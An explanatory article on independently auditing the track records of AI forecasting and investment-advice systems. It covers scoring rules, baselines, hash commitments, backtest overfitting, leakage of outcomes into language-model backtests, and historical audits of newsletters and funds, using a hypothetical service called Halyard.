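# Independent long-horizon track record audits for AI forecasting and advisory systems

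## What a track record audit has to establish

A track record audit checks, over a period of years, how good a system's forecasts or advice turned out to be. The auditor must be a party that neither built nor sells the system. The track record is the complete, dated list of the system's forecasts or advice, along with the outcomes. Economists and journalists have examined stock market forecasters in roughly this way for about ninety years. The same exercise now applies to AI systems, meaning language models and the software around them, which give probabilities for elections and interest rates or advise customers on their savings.

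### Forecasts, advice and horizons

A forecast attaches a probability or a number to a stated event, such as a 70 percent chance that a central bank cuts its rate by June, or inflation of 2.4 percent in the year to December. Advice recommends an action, such as moving a tenth of a portfolio from shares to bonds. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. A system might forecast share prices slightly better than the market but recommend so many trades that commissions cancel the gain. The value of advice also depends on what the customer would have done without it, which nobody observes.

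Halyard is a hypothetical AI service that answers 500 forecasting questions a year and issues one portfolio recommendation a month. The company that sells it replaces the underlying model twice a year. After five years, Halyard has made 2,500 forecasts and 60 portfolio recommendations. But that record covers ten versions, where a version is one fixed combination of model, prompts, tools and data sources. Each version made only about 250 forecasts and six recommendations.

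AI developers usually measure their systems with benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that a system works through once. This works well for arithmetic or coding, where the right answers don't change, but less well for forecasting, because events in the same few months tend to share causes. If Halyard tends to predict little change, it will look excellent after answering a hundred questions during a calm quarter. This tendency becomes a visible fault only in a crisis, and a record built over years has a fair chance of including one.

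"Long-horizon" can describe either the audit or the forecast. If nearly all of Halyard's questions resolve within three months, an auditor who collects them for five years has a long record of short forecasts. Building that record mostly takes patience and careful record-keeping. A long-horizon forecast might be a probability, stated in 2026, that a fusion plant will be supplying some country's grid by 2036. Such forecasts are harder to audit because the company will have replaced Halyard's model about twenty times before anyone can score the answer, and success on three-month questions is only indirect evidence about ten-year ones.

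### Scores, baselines and risk

For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N questions, with stated probabilities p and outcomes o:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The table gives worked examples for three invented questions, with Halyard's probabilities beside those from a prediction market. Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough probability.

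| Question | Outcome | Halyard | Squared gap | Market | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts its rate by June | Yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Governing party loses its majority | No (0) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Oil ends the year above $100 | No (0) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.18** | | **0.07** |

Halyard's 0.18 is better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent to every question, but a customer who used the market prices as forecasts would have scored 0.07. The market is a baseline here, the simple alternative that a system must beat to be worth paying for. Other common baselines are an index fund, which holds the whole stock market at low cost, and a base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past. Three questions are far too few to judge by, and about nine tenths of Halyard's total penalty comes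 from the election question.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If that probability is p and the forecaster states q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70 percent and 0.30 if it reports 100 percent. Honest reporting does not reduce the first term, which is largest for events near 50 percent. A forecaster with hard questions will therefore tend to score worse than an equally good one with easy questions, so an auditor cannot rank the two by raw scores alone.

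With investment advice the score is a return, and a return also needs a baseline. Metrick (2002), in *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics*, gives the example of a fund manager who earns 20 percent a year for five years while the stock market earns 10. Economists subtract the baseline, which they call the benchmark, and call the remainder the abnormal return. Some of that remainder may be a reward for taking risk. An investor with no insight who borrows to hold twice as many shares will usually beat the market in a good decade, and will lose about twice as much in a bad one.

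A risk-adjusted return accounts for this. The most common version, the Sharpe ratio, divides the return above that of a safe asset by the volatility of the returns, or how widely they vary from month to month. Adjusting for risk can change which of two records looks better. The Prudent Speculator, an American investment newsletter, gained an average of 14.5 percent a year across its portfolios between June 1980 and January 2026, against 12.0 percent for the US stock market, according to Hulbert Ratings' *Performance through 1-31-2026 from when Hulbert began tracking newsletter* (2026). But its monthly returns were nearly twice as volatile, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the market's, 0.49 against 0.56. Whether the newsletter beat the market depends on the measure used, so an auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results.

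### Five questions for the auditor

An audit has to establish that the record is complete. Suppose Halyard's Brier score over a year's 500 questions is 0.20, and the company leaves out the 100 worst answers, which averaged 0.60. The remaining 400 average 0.10, so the company has halved its score even though every forecast it still shows is genuine. Much the same can happen without dishonesty. Companies withdraw products that do badly, and the records of those products disappear with them. The remaining products then make the whole field look better than it was, an effect statisticians call survivorship bias.

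An audit has to establish that the forecasts were made before the outcomes occurred. The auditor can show this for a live record. A backtest is a simulated record, which the developer produces by running the system on past events whose outcomes are already known. Backtests take little time or money, but they have long been open to abuse because a developer can keep adjusting a method until it fits the past. Language models add the problem of leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the forecasting system. For example, a model's training data may include reports about last year's election.

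An audit has to establish whether the record was scored fairly, against a sensible baseline. In the example above, Halyard looks useful compared with a coin flip and useless compared with a market, so anyone free to choose the baseline afterwards can get either result.

An audit has to establish whether the system now on sale produced the record. A new subscriber to Halyard gets the latest version, but most of the five-year record comes from the nine versions before it. Investors face the same problem when a fund keeps its name after the manager who earned its reputation has left. How relevant the old results are to the new version depends on how much the company carried over, which outsiders can rarely see.

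An audit has to establish whether luck could explain the record. With investment returns, it can for much longer than most people expect. For a typical portfolio of 100 stocks followed for ten years, Metrick puts the standard error of the abnormal return at about 3 percent a year, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 percentage points wide. A manager with no skill could easily finish the decade 4 points a year ahead, while one with a real advantage of 3 points a year, which would be superb, could easily finish with no measured advantage. Luck is even harder to rule out when the record was picked from many, because the best of them will look good even if nobody in the group has any skill. In a 17-year sample of 153 newsletters, Metrick found that the best performer was not unusual for a group of that size.

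Halyard's 60 monthly recommendations span five years, half as long as Metrick's ten, so they probably won't do much to rule out luck. Its 2,500 forecasts are more promising, but testing them for luck conflicts with checking whether the record belongs to the current system. Pooling all ten versions may give the auditor enough forecasts to rule out chance, but the pooled record doesn't describe a system anyone can buy. Using only the latest version leaves the auditor with at most 250 questions.

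### From Cowles to the AI contests

Alfred Cowles published a market forecasting newsletter until 1931, when he closed it and told his subscribers that he did not know enough to predict the market. By then he had been testing other forecasters for some years. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) reported the results for both the choice of individual stocks and the prediction of the market as a whole.

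Cowles's work took four and a half years, with prices and dividends collected by hand. The roughly 7,500 stock recommendations that sixteen financial services made between January 1928 and July 1932 did worse than the average common stock by 1.43 percent a year. The stocks that twenty fire insurance companies picked for themselves fell short by 1.20 percent a year. According to a summary of Cowles's findings reprinted in Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, twenty-four publications that tried to predict the market's direction did 4 percent a year worse than the average of purely random performances.

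Cowles also tested whether luck could explain the few good records. *Eighty-one years later* (Edwards, 2013) describes how Cowles used playing cards to simulate random portfolios and see what results luck alone could produce. The most successful of the 24 market forecasters did little or no better than that, and the least successful did worse than chance could reasonably explain.

One of Cowles's verdicts has not held up. He also examined 26 years of editorials by William Peter Hamilton, editor of the *Wall Street Journal* and the best-known exponent of the Dow Theory, a method of reading the market's direction from its past movements. Hamilton made 90 calls on changes in the market, 45 of them right and 45 wrong. An investor who followed him would have earned 12 percent a year, against 15.5 percent from holding the stocks in the Dow Jones index. But Cowles compared plain returns, which ignored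 the risk an investor avoided by leaving the market whenever Hamilton turned pessimistic. *The Dow Theory* (Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar, 1998) reviewed the same editorials and adjusted for risk, and Hamilton came out ahead, so the verdict on his record depended on how his calls were scored.

In a 1944 follow-up, Cowles extended the records of 11 forecasters to between 10 and 15½ years. More than half of the original 24 publications had closed by then. He again reported no evidence of an ability to predict the market, and he complained that many forecasts were too vague to score with confidence. However, Dimanid and Veloce (2010) note in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* that Cowles accepted one forecaster's long run of success as more than chance. Cowles did not name the forecaster, so his readers could not use the finding.

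Cowles ran two studies, twelve years apart. Mark Hulbert turned the idea into a regular publication, the *Hulbert Financial Digest*, in 1980. CBS News' *Don't be misled by financial newsletters* recounts that he decided to check investment advisers' claims after hearing them boast at a 1979 conference of gains that in some cases exceeded 100 percent a year. Hulbert and his analysts subscribed to newsletters anonymously and priced each recommended trade at what an ordinary subscriber could have got. Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee* reports that, of the advisers for whom he had complete data, fewer than 10 percent beat the stock market between mid-1980 and January 2016. The digest's owner, Dow Jones, did not regard it as profitable and closed it that month. Hulbert carried on through a new company, Hulbert Ratings, which charges newsletters a flat fee to be tracked.

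The investment industry wrote its own rules for reporting performance. According to *A Novel Concept* (Detamore, 2007), the misuse of performance figures led the US Securities and Exchange Commission to consider regulation in 1987, and an analysts' association drew up guidelines before the commission could act. Those guidelines grew into the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), first published in 1999. The 2020 edition, *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (CFA Institute, 2019), sets out how firms must calculate and present their results, and recommends outside verification but does not require it. More than 1,600 organizations claim to comply, including the 25 largest asset managers, according to *Global Investment Performance Standards* (Shashoua, 2026). A firm with poor results can still comply if it reports them properly.

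Since 2002, the index company S&P Dow Jones Indices has published a scorecard called SPIVA that compares actively managed funds with market indexes and counts funds that closed during the period measured as losers. Ganti's *Measuring the Managers* reports that 79 percent of active funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in 2025. The publisher has a stake in the result because it earns fees from the index funds that such figures make attractive, but anyone with the fund data can repeat the count.

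Ongoing public tests of AI forecasters are much newer. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, launched ForecastBench in 2024 to score language models on their predictions of events that had not yet happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus began testing AI systems around the same time, and its *FutureEval* (2026) combines several such tests. Metaculus gives the major models an identical prompt on most of its open questions and ranks them as the outcomes become known. It also runs tournaments for bots built by outside developers, with $175,000 a year in prizes, and has professional human forecasters answer some of the questions for comparison.

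As of May 2026, the professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every season. Metaculus added that every outside claim that bots match the best humans relied on backtests, and that nobody had reproduced such a result on live questions.

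## Live, self-reported and backtested records

How far an auditor can trust a track record depends on who recorded it and when. The best evidence is a live record that the auditor collects as the system makes its forecasts. A self-reported record is weaker because the seller could have lost or changed entries before handing it over. A backtest is weaker still, because the developer knew every outcome before running the system.

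### Hulbert's capture rules

Mark Hulbert compiled live records of investment newsletters. According to Kiplinger's *Four Top Performing Newsletters*, he subscribed to each one in a friend's name so that he would not receive an issue before anyone else. A publisher who knew which copy was Hulbert's could have sent it early, and he would then have recorded purchases at prices that other readers could not get.

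The time at which an issue arrives determines the price of each recommended trade. Hulbert Financial Digest's *How We Calculate Newsletters' Track Records* sets out the rules, which follow the hours of the New York Stock Exchange:

| When the issue arrives | Price used for the trade |
|---|---|
| Before the market opens | Average of that day's high and low |
| While the market is open | That day's closing price |
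| After the market closes | Average of the next day's high and low |

An adviser who wants a different price, such as the opening price, has to say so. The digest then moves the price against the subscriber to allow for the spread, which is the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. It also deducts a commission similar to what the largest discount brokers charge, currently 0.05 percent for shares and 1.5 percent for options. It credits dividends and ignores taxes. When advice is too vague to price, the digest uses a standard method to build a portfolio from it.

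Suppose a newsletter arrives at 7 a.m. and recommends a share that closed at $50 the day before. Readers rush to buy, and the share trades between $53 and $55 that day. Under Hulbert's rules, the purchase price is $54, plus about five cents for the spread and the commission. If the share ends the year at $60, the publisher may advertise a 20 percent gain. A subscriber who bought that day at Hulbert's price has gained 11 percent, before the cost of selling.

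Hulbert has advised readers to make a small version of this check themselves. They can follow a newsletter on paper during a trial subscription and see whether they could have traded at the prices it reports.

### Capturing an AI service's output

An auditor can capture Halyard's forecasts in much the same way, by opening ordinary paid accounts with names and payment details that the company has no reason to connect with the audit. If the company recognized the accounts, it could give them a better model or more computing time per question.

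The auditor also has to set the prompts in advance. An AI service answers whatever each customer types, and small changes in wording can change the answer, whereas a newsletter prints the same text for every reader. The auditor writes out each question with its deadline and the source that will settle it, then sends exactly that text in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt because they generate text partly at random. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested trading agents built on six language models in simulated stock markets. Returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. An auditor who asked Halyard the same question five times and kept the most sensible-looking answer would be testing a better system than the one customers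 buy. The auditor should decide beforehand how many times to ask and whether to count the first answer or the median.

The log should hold each answer in full, along with the date and time, the settings, any sources the service cites and whatever the service discloses about its model. It should also record failures, because if Halyard refuses some questions or crashes on them, a log of only successful answers would omit the questions that gave it trouble. When Wang's software cannot read a model's reply, it records the failure and leaves the agent's portfolio unchanged. In a forecasting audit, the auditor could enter the baseline probability for each missing answer, having announced that rule at the start.

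The right baseline for each answer depends on when the answer was given. If Halyard answers at noon, the auditor should compare it with the market price at noon, because an early-morning price may not reflect news that Halyard has already read. Wang measured the effect of careless timing with a simple trading rule. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and bets against the share after a bad headline. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date gave a profit of 0.32 percent per trade, while matching them by the minute of publication and trading at the next opening price gave a loss of 0.067 percent. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first method traded at prices from before the news came out.

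These steps give the auditor a good record, but everyone else still has to trust the auditor. Publishing every forecast immediately would solve that problem, but it would also give away what Halyard's customers pay for and let the company identify the auditor's accounts by searching its logs for the published answers.

The auditor can use a cryptographic hash to commit to a text without revealing it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always produces the same string, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its string, or to find a second text that produces the same string. The auditor can therefore publish the hash of today's forecasts today and the forecasts themselves a year later. Anyone can then hash those forecasts,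 and if the result matches the published hash, the auditor has not changed them.

Hashing alone may not keep a short forecast secret. If the text is just "Halyard, question 17, 70 percent", an outsider could compute the hash for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveals that string together with the forecasts.

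A hash proves that a text existed by a certain date only if the hash was published somewhere the auditor could not backdate, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service. It doesn't prove that the auditor copied Halyard's answers correctly, or that there were no other forecasts. A cheat could publish one hash for "yes" and another for "no", and later reveal only the text that turned out to be right. To rule this out, the auditor can number the questions in advance, put each day's complete log in one file with the previous day's hash, and hash that file. If someone later removes or replaces a day's log, the hash recorded in the next day's file will no longer have a matching log.

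### Deciding what counts

Capture protects only the forecasts within the audit's scope, so the auditor has to define that scope before the record begins. Bob Brinker's newsletter, *Marketimer*, came fourth in Hulbert's ranking for the ten years to the end of 2004. It had gained 13.2 percent a year, against 11.9 percent for the US stock market, with less volatility. But in late 2000 Brinker had wrongly predicted a rally and recommended a losing trade in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100. Hulbert tracked the newsletter's model portfolios, and left the trade out of the record because Brinker had not made it in them. Kiplinger's columnist heard from several angry readers who felt that the record did not reflect all of Brinker's predictions.

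Hulbert's rule is defensible because an auditor who adds remarks from outside the portfolios can make almost any record look better or worse by choosing which remarks to add. Still, a reader who acted on the Nasdaq recommendation took a loss that the published record does not show.

The gap could be much wider for an AI service. Halyard issues one official portfolio recommendation a month, but customers can ask it at any time whether to buy a particular share, and it will usually answer. The official portfolio could be cautious while customers get thousands of bolder tips in the chat. An auditor could audit both and report the results separately, testing the chat with the same set of questions every month. An auditor who covers only the official portfolio should say so next to the result.

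### Records that nobody captured

The Beardstown Ladies, an Illinois investment club, became famous in the 1990s for reporting returns of 23.4 percent a year between 1984 and 1993. Their first book sold more than 800,000 copies. In early 1998 *Chicago* magazine drew attention to a disclaimer in the paperback that the club's "return" might differ from one calculated for a mutual fund or a bank. In *Did Beardstown Blunder?*, Keenan (1998) reported the main suspicion at the time, that the club had counted its members' dues as investment gains.

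The accounting firm Price Waterhouse then audited the books and put the return at 9.1 percent a year. The club's treasurer, Betty Sinnock, blamed a computer input error, probably her own, and the Deseret News reported that the dues were not the cause. The 23.4 percent applied only to 1991 and 1992, but the members had mistaken it for the return over the whole decade. Over those ten years the stock market returned about 15 percent a year with dividends. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $82,000 at the advertised rate, $40,000 in the market, and $24,000 at the club's actual rate.

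By this account nobody lied. The figure went uncorrected because no outsider had checked the club's books. Wiles, in *Their Math Shouldn't Be a Problem*, contrasts the club with mutual funds, which have to buy and sell their own shares every day at a single price. A fund that got its price wrong would sell its shares too cheaply or pay too much to buy them back. Outside firms such as Morningstar compute long-term returns from the daily prices, which makes a mutual fund's record hard to rewrite. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a forecast posted on a public platform while the question is still open.

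Hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy investors, report their monthly returns to commercial databases voluntarily and can change past entries. *Change You Can Believe In?* (Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield, 2012) compared 40 successive copies of these databases from 2007 to 2011. The version published in 2015 covered 12,128 funds, and Patton (2016), in a summary with the same title, reports that 45 percent of them had changed at least one past return. About 21 percent had changed a monthly return by at least one percentage point, at a time when the average monthly return was 0.62 percent.

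One fund in the 2012 version reported a double-digit gain for the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, which put it in the top tenth of all funds. A few months later it revised the gain to a large loss. The fund went on to report more revisions and more poor returns, and it closed in 2009.

Almost half of the revisions changed returns that were more than a year old, and obvious typing errors accounted for less than 2 percent. Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* dismissed most of the revisions as tinkering, arguing that investors know early figures are estimates. That could explain the roughly one quarter of revisions that concerned recent months. Funds that had revised their histories later earned about 3.6 percentage points a year less than funds that had not.

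Downward revisions were larger and more common than upward ones, and they hurt investors who had chosen a fund based on the returns it first reported. An auditor with only the latest copy of the database would see the corrected returns but not the ones those investors saw.

Databases can also change without any involvement from the people they cover. I/B/E/S is a commercial database of brokerage analysts' buy, hold and sell recommendations, and researchers have often used it to test whether analysts can pick shares. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven downloads of the database from between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6 and 21.7 percent of the records for the same past period differed from one download to the next. They counted about 131,000 deleted records, 74,000 added records, 24,000 that had lost the analyst's name and 16,000 in which the recommendation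 had changed, for example from "buy" to "hold". Thomson Financial, which ran the database, attributed most of the changes to inadvertent data-handling errors, although some brokers had asked it to restate their old ratings on a new scale.

Recommendations far from the consensus were especially likely to change, so the errors did not cancel out. In the 2004 download, share prices rose by an average of 2.30 percent in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02 percent in the corrected 2007 download. Two careful researchers could have reached different conclusions about the same analysts just because they downloaded the data in different years. An auditor should therefore keep and hash a dated copy of every record, even when a reputable company maintains the original.

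Under the CFA Institute's GIPS standards, an investment firm that finds a material error in a performance report must correct it and send the new version to current clients who received the old one. Firms must also keep the data behind the figures in their reports, and they may not use a change in their organization as a reason to alter past performance. An auditor of AI systems can follow the same principle by adding a dated correction to the log and leaving the original entry in place.

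### Why backtests look better than live results

A developer who keeps adjusting a backtest does not need many attempts to get an impressive result.

If a developer tests ten unrelated, worthless trading strategies on five years of past prices, the best one will on average show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7, higher than the US stock market's 0.56 since 1980. The measured ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, and the highest of ten such results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. With 45 strategies, the best would on average reach about 1.

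*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves the general result and calls the practice "backtest overfitting". It notes that few analysts report how many versions they tried, and that without this number an investor cannot tell how much of a good backtest result comes from overfitting.

In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a website where people wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. They compared each algorithm's backtest with its results on at least six months of later market data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run while developing an algorithm, the larger the gap tended to be between its backtest and later results.

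Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) describes a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 strategies sponsored by investment banks. The strategies' Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73 percent between the backtest and the live period, and the most complex strategies lost the most. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, since a strategy can also stop working when other investors copy it, but customers get worse performance than the backtest showed in either case.

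### How outcomes leak into language model backtests

A conventional trading algorithm uses only the data its developer supplies. A language model has also been trained on a large part of the internet and may search the web while it answers, so a developer has much less control over the information it uses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways outcomes can reach the model. The table gives an example and a partial remedy for each.

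| Route | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test date gives away the answer | A 2025 backtest asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes" | Use only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date |
| The question comes from later news | "Will a body be found inside a trash can" on one particular block in Detroit? | Use questions that people asked before the event |
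| A web page changes after its stated date | A page dated January 2024 mentions a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October | Search a saved archive of old pages |
| The search engine ranks old pages using later knowledge | A search for "wuhan" before December 2018 gives prominence to its Institute of Virology, which became world-famous in the pandemic | Use a simple or older ranking method |
| The model knows about events after its stated cutoff | A version of GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023 gives the date of a Biden–Xi meeting that November, once a prompt tells it that its cutoff is later | Use only events from after the model's release |
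| The developer's standing instructions contain later facts | The Claude app's instructions reportedly named the president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024 | Save the instructions and check them |

The Biden–Xi example is weaker than some of the others. Newspapers had discussed a possible Biden–Xi meeting in October 2023, so GPT-4o may have guessed the date. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not prove leakage had raised any published score.

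El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured the effect for web searches. They searched Google for 393 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known, using its date filter to exclude anything from after each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent of the questions, and for 55 percent with DuckDuckGo. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article whose list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023.

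They then had a language model forecast using some of the pages. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. With pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, the score improved to 0.108, so leaked information accounted for almost all of the model's apparent skill on these questions. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because all 93 questions in this test had at least one page that revealed the answer.

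Developers can add other protections to a date filter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters searches by date, uses a language model to screen the results for later information, applies date limits to its other tools, and blocks web pages that report how the question was settled. These measures should stop many of the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found, but no search filter can remove what a model learned in training.

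Wang tested that memory directly by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without supplying any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model named the right direction 75 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53 percent. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual movements was 0.69. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, low enough to be due to chance.

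Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably keep that knowledge out of its forecasts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a test of nine models on 477 forecasting questions. When the models might already know about an event, the prompt told them to reason as if it were an earlier date. Their written reasoning appeared to follow this instruction, but their accuracy still reflected later knowledge. An auditor therefore cannot rule out leakage just because a model's explanations don't mention the outcome.

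Leaks through the developer's own software are easier to catch. Wang's benchmark replays each run on copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after a chosen day. Everything the model saw up to that day should be identical in all the copies, and any difference means later information leaked in. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, as long as the agent made a decision on the chosen days.

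### Retesting AI trading strategies

Many published claims for AI trading systems rest on short backtests of a few famous companies. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two of these systems, FinMem and FinAgent, whose original tests covered six months and five or six shares. FinMem's developers had reported a 62 percent gain from trading Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. Li and colleagues reran it over the same months and got a 20 percent gain with one OpenAI model and 5 percent with another. Both results still beat holding Tesla, which lost 20 percent, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the setup.

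The advantage mostly disappeared in longer and broader tests. Over two decades of data, with shares picked at random, buying and holding earned an average of 6.7 percent a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5 percent and FinMem made a small loss. When the test used shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0 percent a year against 9.9 percent for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.10 against 0.38.

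Most of those years fell before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have memorized some of what happened. That should have helped them, which makes their weak results more convincing. Wang tested newer models, with stricter control over the timing of news, and found similar results. In 91 runs covering a rising market, a falling market and a crash, no agent earned an abnormal return statistically distinguishable from zero. In the median run, 78 percent of the return came from exposure to the market and to broad investment styles, which a customer could have bought cheaply through index funds.

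### Backtests as a first screen

Despite these problems, a backtest is a quick way to decide which systems are worth testing live. A live test of Halyard's latest version would take months and might not include a crisis. A developer can immediately run the new version through the crash of 2020, when US shares lost a third of their value in 23 trading days. Backtests also allow fair comparisons between old and new models, whereas a model released next year cannot enter this year's live contest.

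An auditor learns more from a failed backtest than from a successful one. Leakage and repeated attempts usually raise the score, so a system that still cannot beat its baseline probably won't beat it in live use. The developer can drop it and save the cost of a year's testing. A good result is a reason to begin a live test. Although it is still a simulation, it deserves more weight if the developer discloses every version tried and uses only events from after the model's release.

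The auditor should therefore keep backtested and live results apart. Provision 1.A.27 of the GIPS standards forbids investment firms from linking actual performance to historical theoretical performance. Linking means chaining the returns from successive periods into a single figure. Suppose Halyard's backtest shows a gain of 20 percent a year for five years, and its recommendations then earn 3 percent in their first live year. The linked record would show about 17 percent a year over six years, although no customer had earned more than 3 percent. The same rule suits forecasts. The auditor can report Brier scores for backtested and live questions in separate columns, each with its number of questions.

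## Scoring forecasts when questions and rivals change

Suppose Halyard's live Brier score is 0.12 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2029. The service may have got worse, or the 2029 questions may have been harder because of a banking crisis and several close elections. Raw scores can't show which explanation is right, and even a routine change in the mix of questions can alter them substantially. About 70 percent of the questions on Metaculus's main site resolve as "no", according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. A system that gave every question a 30 percent chance of "yes" would score 0.21 on such questions. If the auditor switched to a source where half the answers were "yes", the same system would score 0.29.

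Rivals also change. A customer in 2029 may want to compare Halyard with a service that closed in 2028, although the two never answered the same question. Several methods allow such comparisons, but each assumes that something stayed the same.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

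Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

The log score is 0 at best and otherwise negative. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and states q expects a score of p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. The log score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a forecast of 90 percent and 0.98 for a forecast of 99 percent. The log score for the same two forecasts doubles from −2.3 to −4.6, and a forecast of 100 percent scores negative infinity.

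Two honest auditors could therefore rank the same systems differently if one used the Brier score and the other used the log score. Suppose 98 of 100 events happen. A system that always says 99.99 percent gets a Brier score of 0.020, which is better than the 0.030 for a system that always says 88 percent. But the more cautious system has the better log score, −0.168 compared with −0.184, because the log score heavily penalizes the confident system for the two events that did not happen.

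Metaculus uses log scores, so it has to guard against these extreme losses. Its software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range the question allows. Metaculus acknowledges that bots are therefore not penalized for their worst numerical forecasts.

### Scores relative to a baseline or a field

A skill score measures how much of the baseline's error a system removes:

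Skill score = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A positive skill score means the system beat the baseline, and 1 is perfect. On the three invented questions scored earlier, Halyard's Brier score of 0.18 gives a skill score of 0.28 against always answering 50 percent, and −1.57 against the market's 0.07. Dividing by the baseline's score can exaggerate small differences when the baseline is very accurate, so some auditors subtract one Brier score from the other instead. By that measure, Halyard was 0.11 worse than the market.

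Subtracting the market's score helps only when systems have answered different questions. *Beyond Brier* points out that if they all answered the same ones, the auditor subtracts the same number from every score and the ranking doesn't change.

Metaculus compares forecasters with one another. If a forecaster gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, its peer score at that moment is:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters)

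If three forecasters gave 80, 60 and 40 percent to an event that happened, their peer scores would be about 49, 6 and −55. The scores always add up to zero, so zero means average accuracy for that group. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, but most of that effect cancels out in the peer scores.

A forecaster's peer score depends partly on who else takes part. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that Metaculus built on OpenAI's o3 model came second out of 96. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran an o3 bot with much the same instructions, and it finished outside the top 20 of 173. Its forecasts may have been no worse, because the other bots had improved.

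### Adjusting for difficulty

A two-way model separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the forecasters. It treats the Brier score b of forecaster i on question j as a sum:

bᵢⱼ = question effectⱼ + forecaster effectᵢ + random error

A high question effect means the question was hard for everyone, and a low forecaster effect means the forecaster was good. The auditor needs some forecasters who answered more than one set of questions to estimate both.

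For Halyard, the auditor could run the same reference model on equal numbers of questions in 2027 and 2029. The table shows the results.

| | 2027 questions | 2029 questions | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halyard, 2027 version | 0.12 | – | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Halyard, 2029 version | – | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Reference model | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The 2029 version comes out ahead of the 2027 version after adjusting for question difficulty, although its raw score is much worse. The reference model scored 0.10 worse in 2029 than in 2027, which suggests that the 2029 questions were harder. The 2027 version beat the reference model by 0.02, and the 2029 version beat it by 0.06. Subtracting those margins from the reference model's average score of 0.19 gives adjusted scores of 0.17 for the 2027 version and 0.13 for the 2029 version, where lower is better.

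With dozens of systems, the auditor uses software to find the set of effects that best fits all the scores. The auditor can still compare two systems that share no questions if a chain of other systems connects them, although each link adds some error.

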